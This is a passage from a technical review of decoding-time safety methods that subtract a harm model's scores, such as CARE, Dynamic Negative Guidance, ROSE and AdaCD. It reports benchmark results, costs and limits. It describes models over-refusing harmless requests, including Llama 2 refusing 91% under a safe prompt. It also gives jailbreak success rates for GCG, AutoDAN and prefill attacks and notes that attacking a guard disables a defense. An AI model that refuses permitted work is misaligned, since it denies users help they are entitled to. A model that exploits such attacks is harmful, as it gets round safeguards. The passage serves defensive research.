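*CARE* compares constant and triggered subtraction more cleanly, because both versions use the same two models, formula and strengths. In the triggered version, the program hides the latest 40 tokens from the user. After every 20 new tokens, a guard model reads the request and the response so far and classifies the response as safe or unsafe. If it is unsafe, the program deletes the hidden tokens and rewrites that passage with subtraction switched on, trying up to five times.

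At a strength of 1, adding the guard reduced the share of harmful responses from 6.55% to 4.57% and raised quality from almost zero to 49.63. Quality is the percentage of comparisons with GPT-4o's answers that the system won, with GPT-4o as the judge. The guard therefore prevented nearly all the damage that subtraction did to ordinary responses.

The experiments also tested other ways to rewrite the passage after the guard detected harm, and these are more revealing about subtraction itself.

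| How the program rewrites the passage | Harmful responses | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| With no change | 10.06% | 58.34 |
| Subtraction, strength 0.5 | 9.17% | 57.70 |
| Subtraction, strength 1 | 4.57% | 49.63 |
| Starting with "oh I'm sorry, I just realized" | 6.09% | 55.24 |
| Starting with a criticism of its own answer | 4.53% | 55.95 |

Subtraction at a strength of 0.5 reduced harm little more than having the model try again. At a strength of 1, it worked about as well as asking the model to criticize its own answer, but it lowered quality more. Inserting a fixed apology, which needs no second model, achieved most of this reduction in harm.

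The guard limits how much text the formula affects but doesn't fix the formula, so subtraction at a strength of 1 probably still produced a lot of broken text in the passages where the program used it. In another version, once the guard detected harm, the program kept subtracting until the end of the response. This reduced harmful responses further, to 3.54%, but also lowered quality to 45.41.

The guard model also judged which finished responses were harmful. It would probably miss the same kinds of harm in both roles, so the remaining 4.57% likely consists mostly of harm that the guard could detect but the program failed to remove, and the true rate may be higher.

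Other work supports gating, though not specifically for subtraction. Kim and Cho (2023), in *GTA*, added gates to several existing methods of controlling text and report about the same reduction in toxicity without the usual loss of performance. *GAPS* (2026) builds on methods that correct a model's internal activations. Earlier methods already chose which tokens to correct, and *GAPS* adds gates that choose which individual activations to change. In tests on Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B, it reports equal or lower perplexity at any given level of toxicity. The added gates also preserved much more of Gemma's MMLU score but made little difference to Qwen's.

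### Removing a class of images

The most direct tests of the theory come from image generators. Dynamic Negative Guidance subtracts more strongly when the estimated odds of harm are higher. It estimates those odds from the two models' own predictions, so it needs no separate detector. In a 2024 paper, Koulischer and colleagues compared it with ordinary negative prompting, which uses a constant strength.

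They first tried to remove one class of images from models trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each test, they trained a second model only on the unwanted class, such as zeros or airplanes, and used it as the anti-expert. They varied the strength and measured three things:

- Removal is the share of generated images that a classifier still assigns to the unwanted class.
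- Balance is how close the remaining classes come to appearing equally often.
- Quality is a score called FID, which compares the statistics of 10,240 generated images with those of real images from the wanted classes. Lower scores are better.

They removed four classes from each collection, one at a time. When they required nearly all unwanted images to be removed, Dynamic Negative Guidance gave better balance and quality than negative prompting on all eight classes. Negative prompting was also less predictable, with large differences between classes.

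A third method, Safe Latent Diffusion, also varies its strength, but it follows a handmade rule. It acts when the wanted and unwanted predictions are similar, and it can correct some pixels more than others. It did worse than Dynamic Negative Guidance when removal had to be nearly complete. But it produced better images in a milder setting on CIFAR10, where it reduced airplanes from 10% of the output to about 3%. Koulischer and colleagues suggest it did better there because it can change part of an image without changing the rest.

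Even the best method, Dynamic Negative Guidance, removed some of the wrong images. When it removed zeros from the MNIST model, digits that resemble a zero, such as 2 and 5, became less common than they should have been, and 1 and 7 became more common. In theory, this over-suppression would not happen with exact probabilities, so it probably comes from errors in the models or in the estimated odds.

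The tests on Stable Diffusion 2, a general image generator, were much smaller. The researchers wrote five prompts that usually produce certain objects without naming them. A prompt for a British breakfast, for example, tends to produce eggs and sausages. They compared a related negative prompt ("Egg, sausage") with an unrelated one ("The view of a skyline"). A good correction should change the picture only when the negative prompt is related.

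Negative prompting often changed the picture even when the negative prompt was unrelated to it. In one example, the negative prompt "Kids playing football" removed the people from a medieval feast, probably because of the word "Kids". Dynamic Negative Guidance reduced the strength almost to zero for unrelated prompts, and most pictures hardly changed.

To measure this, the researchers used an image model to score how similar each corrected picture was to the original. They subtracted the similarity under the related prompt from the similarity under the unrelated one, so a higher result means a more selective correction. The average was 0.012 for negative prompting and 0.052 for Dynamic Negative Guidance, which scored higher on all five prompts. (The paper prints an average of 0.007 for negative prompting, but the five values it lists average 0.012.)

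This is encouraging, but the researchers chose separate settings for each prompt and did not use an object detector to check that the eggs were gone. They also note that a self-adjusting strength gives users less control. A higher setting always changes the picture more with negative prompting, but with their method the strength can start higher, fall as the picture develops, and end up on nearly the same course as it would from a lower setting. A developer who wants a simple control for harm may find this inconvenient.

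### What carries over to text

The argument for varying the strength of the correction applies to text as well as to images. A constant correction changes harmless output, and the experiments with guards show that limiting when the correction is applied can prevent much of this. The image results are weaker evidence about how well the two models can estimate harm by themselves.

An image generator revises the whole picture at every step, settling the large shapes first, then the content, and finally the fine details. If an egg begins to appear, the estimated odds rise, and the remaining steps can turn it into something else. A language model normally can't revise a word once it has written it, so a late estimate does more damage.

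*CARE*'s rollback lets a language model revise its text to a limited extent. In tests with self-criticism, deleting longer passages reduced the harmful response rate to about 1%, while allowing more attempts on short passages left it near 4.5%. This fits the theory that a correction is most useful where harmful and harmless answers diverge, which may be well before the harm becomes obvious.

Another difference is that a correction to an image can shift a pixel's color slightly at each step, and these shifts add up. A language model has to choose one token or another, and even a small change in probability can lead to a completely different answer.

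The unwanted classes in the image tests were also unusually clear. Every CIFAR10 image has one label, and the anti-expert learned from real examples of the class it was supposed to remove. Harmful text is less clearly defined, and an anti-expert trained on abusive comments also learns their style. In the earlier example, "lol" was 20 times as likely under the anti-expert as under the base model. If the estimated chance of harm was 1%, one "lol" would raise it to 20% and increase the strength from 0.01 to 0.25. A second "lol" would raise the estimate to an impossible 400%, so the program would have to cap it.

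Comparing the anti-expert with an expert trained on clean comments would avoid most of this error, because both models would give "lol" a high probability. A matched pair could therefore help detect harm as well as correct it. SecDecoding uses such a pair to detect likely refusals, but no published test seems to have used a toxic and clean pair both to estimate the odds of harm and to set the strength of the correction.

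### Whether the detector does the work

Developers can still remove a correction that depends on a detector by switching off both, without changing the base model. But the correction is not self-contained, as it was in the original proposal. If a forum changes its definition of abuse, it has to update both the anti-expert and the detector, and the two may be inconsistent.

The detector can also be larger than the correction. *CARE*'s guard has 13 billion parameters, while the model it protects has 7 billion. *CARE* acknowledges that an attack on the guard would disable the whole defense, because the subtraction would never start. An anti-expert that runs all the time doesn't have this weakness, but it does more damage to ordinary text.

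When harmful requests are rare, a detector's false alarms can outnumber its correct detections. If 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones will flag 18 harmful requests and 49 harmless ones. Nearly three-quarters of the requests that trigger the subtraction would be harmless, so it still has to work reasonably well on harmless text, even though it affects much less of it than constant subtraction would.

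A detector also adds a setting to tune, either a threshold or a scale. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* criticizes an earlier detector, GradSafe, because small shifts in calibration can cause large changes in how many harmless prompts it flags. *PromptSafe* (2025), a defense for image generators, avoids a sudden switch between no correction and full correction by training a classifier to score each prompt from 0 to 1 and multiplying the correction by that score. The correction nearly disappears for harmless prompts only if the classifier gives them a low score.

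Some methods detect likely harm with the same models they contrast, which keeps them closer to the idea that harmful behavior is a single removable part. Dynamic Negative Guidance and SecDecoding do this. AdaCD does it differently, by measuring how confidently the model already refuses. The union operator needs no detector, but it responds only to individual tokens.

Once a separate guard has flagged a response as harmful, subtraction has to be weighed against other ways of handling it. In *CARE*, a short prompt without subtraction reduced harm just as much and gave better answers. Refusing would be even easier, and *CARE* suggests it as a fallback if repeated rewriting fails.

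## Independent re-evaluations and running costs

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods. Si, Li and colleagues (2026) provide an outside check in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*. They reviewed 27 papers on methods that change a model's behavior without training it. Of these, 22 aimed to reduce unsafe output or jailbreaks, but few measured side effects or running costs. Si and colleagues then tested several prompts, edits to internal activations and changes to output scores on the same four chat models. One method was ROSE, which subtracts a model's scores under a harmful prompt from its scores under a safe one.

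### ROSE on four models

The safe prompt in the table is Llama 2's standard system prompt, which Zhong and colleagues also used as the wanted prompt in ROSE. Comparing ROSE with the safe prompt alone therefore shows roughly what the subtraction adds. The first column of results comes from 200 harmful requests in HarmBench. The BBQ score is the percentage of correct answers to a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. Another language model rated the MT-Bench answers from 1 to 10.

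| Model | Method | Harmful requests refused (%) | TruthfulQA (%) | BBQ (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 67.5 | 48.7 | 86.7 | 55.6 | 8.18 |
| | Safe prompt | 90.0 | 50.4 | 76.8 | 52.1 | 7.84 |
| | ROSE | 82.5 | 56.1 | 67.7 | 52.4 | 7.16 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 98.5 | 31.5 | 46.1 | 23.7 | 6.96 |
| | Safe prompt | 100 | 32.3 | 42.1 | 22.0 | 5.88 |
| | ROSE | 99.0 | 34.8 | 42.2 | 22.3 | 6.68 |
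| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 90.5 | 30.7 | 83.7 | 45.4 | 7.50 |
| | Safe prompt | 97.5 | 36.1 | 73.9 | 28.4 | 7.85 |
| | ROSE | 83.0 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 28.5 | 7.81 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 88.0 | 41.1 | 94.8 | 63.8 | 8.95 |
| | Safe prompt | 97.5 | 43.3 | 92.4 | 55.7 | 8.94 |
| | ROSE | 70.0 | 53.1 | 86.7 | 48.8 | 8.29 |

All four models refused fewer harmful requests with ROSE than with the safe prompt alone. The two Llama 3.1 models also refused fewer with ROSE than they did uncorrected. The drop on the 70B model, from 88% to 70%, is much too large to be due to chance.

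The cause is probably that, as described earlier, the model refuses to play the harmful role and the program then subtracts its refusals. Si and colleagues also suspect that unsafe responses are especially hard to get from Llama 3. Alpaca, on which Zhong and colleagues got their largest gains, played the role much more readily.

ROSE worked best on truthfulness. It had the highest TruthfulQA score of any single method on every model, and most of the gain came from the subtraction rather than the safe prompt. The harmful prompt also asks for false information, and these models may follow that request more readily than an instruction to be dangerous, which could explain this result.

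Scores on BBQ, the bias test, fell on every model. Si and colleagues suggest that biased answers are hard to elicit, which would leave ROSE with little to subtract. That could explain a lack of improvement, but not the 19-point drop on Mistral. Because BBQ counts correct answers, part of the drop may come from the model getting worse at answering questions rather than becoming more prejudiced.

Both the safe prompt and the subtraction contributed to the losses on MMLU. Llama 3.1 8B lost 17 points both with ROSE and with the safe prompt alone, so subtraction didn't add to its loss. The 70B model lost 15 points with ROSE and about 8 with the safe prompt alone, which leaves about 7 due to subtraction. Llama 2's scores are uninformative because they were already below the 25% expected from guessing.

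Si and colleagues tested two methods that act on a model's output. DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of a model's earlier and later layers, changed most scores only slightly, while ROSE raised some scores and lowered others by large amounts. Their conclusion that output methods bring modest safety gains with little loss of ability therefore fits DoLa but not ROSE.

### Attacks and false refusals

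ROSE did better against jailbreaks. The researchers generated attacks automatically with GCG, which adds an optimized string of characters to a request, and AutoDAN, which writes readable jailbreak prompts. They counted an attack as successful if the model did not refuse. They did not run the attacks on the 70B model because doing so would have taken too much computation. The last column shows false refusals on XSTest.

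| Model | Method | GCG success (%) | AutoDAN success (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 78.0 | 76.0 | 9 |
| | Safe prompt | 10.0 | 61.0 | 23 |
| | ROSE | 18.0 | 25.5 | 12 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 39.5 | 1.0 | 40 |
| | Safe prompt | 29.0 | 1.5 | 91 |
| | ROSE | 30.5 | 1.0 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 58.0 | 71.0 | 5 |
| | Safe prompt | 5.5 | 52.5 | 10 |
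| | ROSE | 14.0 | 21.5 | 14 |

The safe prompt was better against GCG, but ROSE was much better against AutoDAN on the two models where AutoDAN worked. Jailbreaks probably also make the model more likely to play the harmful role, which gives ROSE something useful to subtract. The attacks were not tailored to ROSE, so an attacker who knew about the correction might do better.

As expected, ROSE made false refusals more common on Mistral and Llama 3.1 8B than they were with no correction. But on Llama 2, the safe prompt raised false refusals from 40% to 91%, and the subtraction brought them back to 40%. Llama 2 probably refuses many of these questions under both prompts, so the subtraction largely cancels the refusals. The same effect would explain why ROSE weakened the refusal of harmful requests.

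Activation editing was less reliable than ROSE. Adding a "refusal" direction to Mistral's activations raised its refusal rate for harmful requests from 67.5% to 75%, but lowered its MT-Bench quality score from 8.18 to 5.59. The same method made both Llama 3.1 models refuse less often. Another method, Spectral Editing of Activations (SEA), did little harm to the smaller models when aimed at truthfulness, but reduced the 70B model's MT-Bench score to 1, the lowest possible. Si and colleagues attribute such failures to settings that don't transfer between models.

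### Combining subtraction with other methods

For harm avoidance to be a removable part, it has to work alongside other parts. Si and colleagues tested eight combinations on Llama 2 7B, each of which combined a prompt, an activation edit and an output method. The table compares four of them with their components. The "intention prompt" has the model first analyze what the user wants, and the "goal prompt" gives it a short safety policy with two worked examples. The table uses the version of SEA aimed at truthfulness.

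| Method | GCG success (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | TruthfulQA (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 40 | 31.5 | 6.96 |
| ROSE | 30.5 | 40 | 34.8 | 6.68 |
| Safe prompt | 29.0 | 91 | 32.3 | 5.88 |
| Safe prompt + SEA + DoLa | 25.0 | 83 | 33.7 | 6.20 |
| Safe prompt + SEA + ROSE | 23.5 | 37 | 36.2 | 5.91 |
| Intention prompt | 0.0 | 100 | 34.6 | 4.98 |
| Intention prompt + SEA + ROSE | 2.0 | 81 | 41.4 | 6.34 |
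| Goal prompt | 0.0 | 82 | 28.5 | 6.24 |
| Goal prompt + SEA + ROSE | 4.0 | 81 | 31.3 | 4.71 |

The two combinations with the safe prompt differ only in their output method. Replacing DoLa with ROSE reduced false refusals from 83% to 37% without making the GCG attack more successful. This is the study's best evidence that subtraction can be useful as part of a larger system, though here it helped by making the model less overcautious.

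The parts do not combine predictably. Adding SEA and ROSE raised answer quality from 4.98 to 6.34 with the intention prompt, but lowered it from 6.24 to 4.71 with the goal prompt. A developer who changed the prompt would therefore have to test the whole system again. Three other combinations used ROSE with a version of SEA aimed at bias, and all scored below 2 on MT-Bench. ROSE probably wasn't responsible, because that version of SEA scored only 1.5 by itself.

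No combination improved safety, truthfulness and bias all at once. The researchers preferred the combination with DoLa overall, despite its many false refusals. They tested combinations only on Llama 2 7B, which already refused 98.5% of plain harmful requests, so the results are weak evidence about models that need more protection.

### What the scores leave out

All of these refusal rates are uncertain because Si and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list that includes single words such as "illegal" and "harmful". A response that calls a request illegal and then fulfills it would count as a refusal. A response that gently steers the user toward help might not count, and broken text wouldn't either. ROSE's lower refusal rates on Llama 3.1 are therefore a warning sign, but they don't prove that it gave more harmful answers.

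This measure fails badly on another of the prompts, SAGE, which tells the model to judge whether a request is safe before answering it. With SAGE, Mistral appeared to refuse every harmless request in XSTest, yet its MT-Bench score rose from 8.18 to 9.05. The safety judgments probably contained words on the list, which would make the answers count as refusals.

Qi and colleagues tested AdaCD using WildGuard, a model trained to recognize refusals and harmful responses. They chose it over phrase matching because different models word their refusals differently. They also rechecked Qwen3's answers to XSTest with GPT-4, which counted slightly fewer false refusals than WildGuard, but AdaCD still had the lowest rate.

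Another weakness of toxicity scores is that the classifier can change. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts openings with the version of Perspective API available in February 2023. The number of toxic openings fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a 46% drop (the paper gives 49%). Some of the old scores were plainly wrong. For example, the score for an opening about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01.

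The changes also affected comparisons between models. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored text from 37 models in a public benchmark, one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. They also rescored text from several detoxification methods, and the average maximum toxicity of one recent method, UDDIA, fell from 0.332 to 0.236 for the same text. UDDIA's paper had compared its own new scores with older scores copied from Liu and colleagues. When all the text was scored with the same version of the classifier, UDDIA looked worse relative to the other methods. The 2021 pair kept its position, so its advantage over GPT-2 and GeDi doesn't depend on the version.

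Researchers will be unable to make such checks after December 31, 2026, when Perspective API will close, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, warn that the closure will leave results that no one can reproduce. To compare a new form of subtraction with older methods, researchers will have to rerun those methods or find the text they generated, if it was published, and score everything with another classifier.

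Perplexity can exaggerate damage because it rises with any unusual wording, including good writing. The 2021 pair's 27% increase in perplexity made no difference to human raters, but the much larger increases in some later experiments probably would.

### Running costs

Running a second or third model for every token takes time. The table compares each method with the uncorrected model in the same study.

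| Method | Base model | Time relative to no correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pair, small models | GPT-2 Large | 2.0 times |
| Anti-expert alone, large model | GPT-2 Large | 2.6 times |
| Pair, large models | GPT-2 Large | 3.6 times |
| Pair, small models (2026 replication) | GPT-2 Small | about 10 times |
| ROSE | Four models, 7B to 70B | 2.0 to 2.2 times |
| SelfCD | Three models, 8B to 9B | 2.0 to 2.1 times |
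| AdaCD | Three models, 8B to 9B | 1.02 to 1.05 times |

Liu and colleagues measured 0.094 seconds for a 20-token continuation from GPT-2 Large and 0.334 seconds with the large pair added. Three models of the same size should take about three times as long as one, plus some time to combine the scores. The small pair doubled the time, even though its two models together have about a third as many parameters as GPT-2 Large. Small models therefore add more time than their size suggests, at least with a base model this small.

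The replication by Surana and colleagues took 2.0 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for GPT-2 Small alone. They attribute the slowdown to running three models, combining their scores and accessing more memory. But the three models were the same size, so running them all explains only a threefold increase. Much of the rest probably comes from inefficient code, so the tenfold slowdown shouldn't be taken as typical.

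ROSE and SelfCD take about twice as long to generate text because they run one model twice. They need little extra memory, since both runs use the same weights. On Llama 2, ROSE raised peak memory by 4%. A separate anti-expert has its own weights, which take up memory even when the correction is off, unless the developer unloads them.

AdaCD uses much less compute because it corrects only the first ten tokens. A 300-token answer needs 310 runs of the model instead of 300, an increase of about 3%. Correcting every token would have reduced false refusals by at most one more percentage point. This shortcut suits refusal but is less suited to toxic language, which can appear anywhere in a text.

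### Who can use it

All these methods need the model's logits or, as in the GPT-3 experiment, at least the probabilities of its most likely tokens. Si and colleagues note that users who receive only finished text can only change the prompt. The company that runs a closed model could still use subtraction and let customers choose its strength. For everyone else, a removable harm model is practical mainly with open-weight models, which they can download and run themselves.

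### Models that reason before answering

The tests lag behind current models. Si and colleagues found that about half the papers they reviewed had no results for models above roughly 12 billion parameters, and that most tests used the Llama family. The newest models in their own tests date from 2024. Qi and colleagues tested the more recent Qwen3, but they switched off its thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering, and they tested no model as large as 70 billion parameters.

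Results with thinking switched off may not apply when it is on. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared the two modes in ten models. The models tended to be less safe on plain requests when they reasoned first, but reasoning helped against attacks that supply the beginning of a harmful response. On one set of harmful requests, such an attack succeeded 35.2% of the time against OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B with fast thinking, and never with slow thinking.

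When a model reasons before answering, its first ten tokens are the start of its reasoning, not its answer, so AdaCD might act before the model has considered whether to refuse. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes its study of how refusals emerge during reasoning as a first step, so there is little research on where the correction would work better. Correcting the entire reasoning could also backfire, because a model may need to describe a danger to recognize it, and a harm model could suppress that description.

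Two methods from 2026 apply subtraction to reasoning, though for other purposes. *DoubtLess* (2026) shortens reasoning by running a second model under a "brief" prompt and a "verbose" prompt and adding the difference to the main model's logits. The main model then writes the answer without this correction. The program also restores the main model's scores for the tokens that end the reasoning, so subtraction can't end it directly. A correction for harmful behavior could use the same safeguards.

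*Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) presents a method for making reasoning more accurate, which saves time by correcting only the tokens the model predicts with low confidence. Using this approach to prevent harm would be riskier, because a model that has begun a dangerous answer may predict the next token with high confidence, and the method would then leave that token uncorrected.

The closest published test on harm compares whole answers instead of individual tokens. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) starts from the premise that a model trained to reason about safety still gets some unsafe behavior from its base model. The method generates several answers and chooses among them by comparison with the base model. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one version reduced the success rates of three sets of harmful prompts from 13–19% to 2.5–4.4%. Accuracy on math problems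 rose from 20.0% to 36.2%, but MMLU fell from 40.9% to 35.5%. Judging complete answers avoids the errors of correcting one token at a time, but the model has to write several answers for every request. Apparently no one has yet subtracted a harm model's scores while a model reasons.
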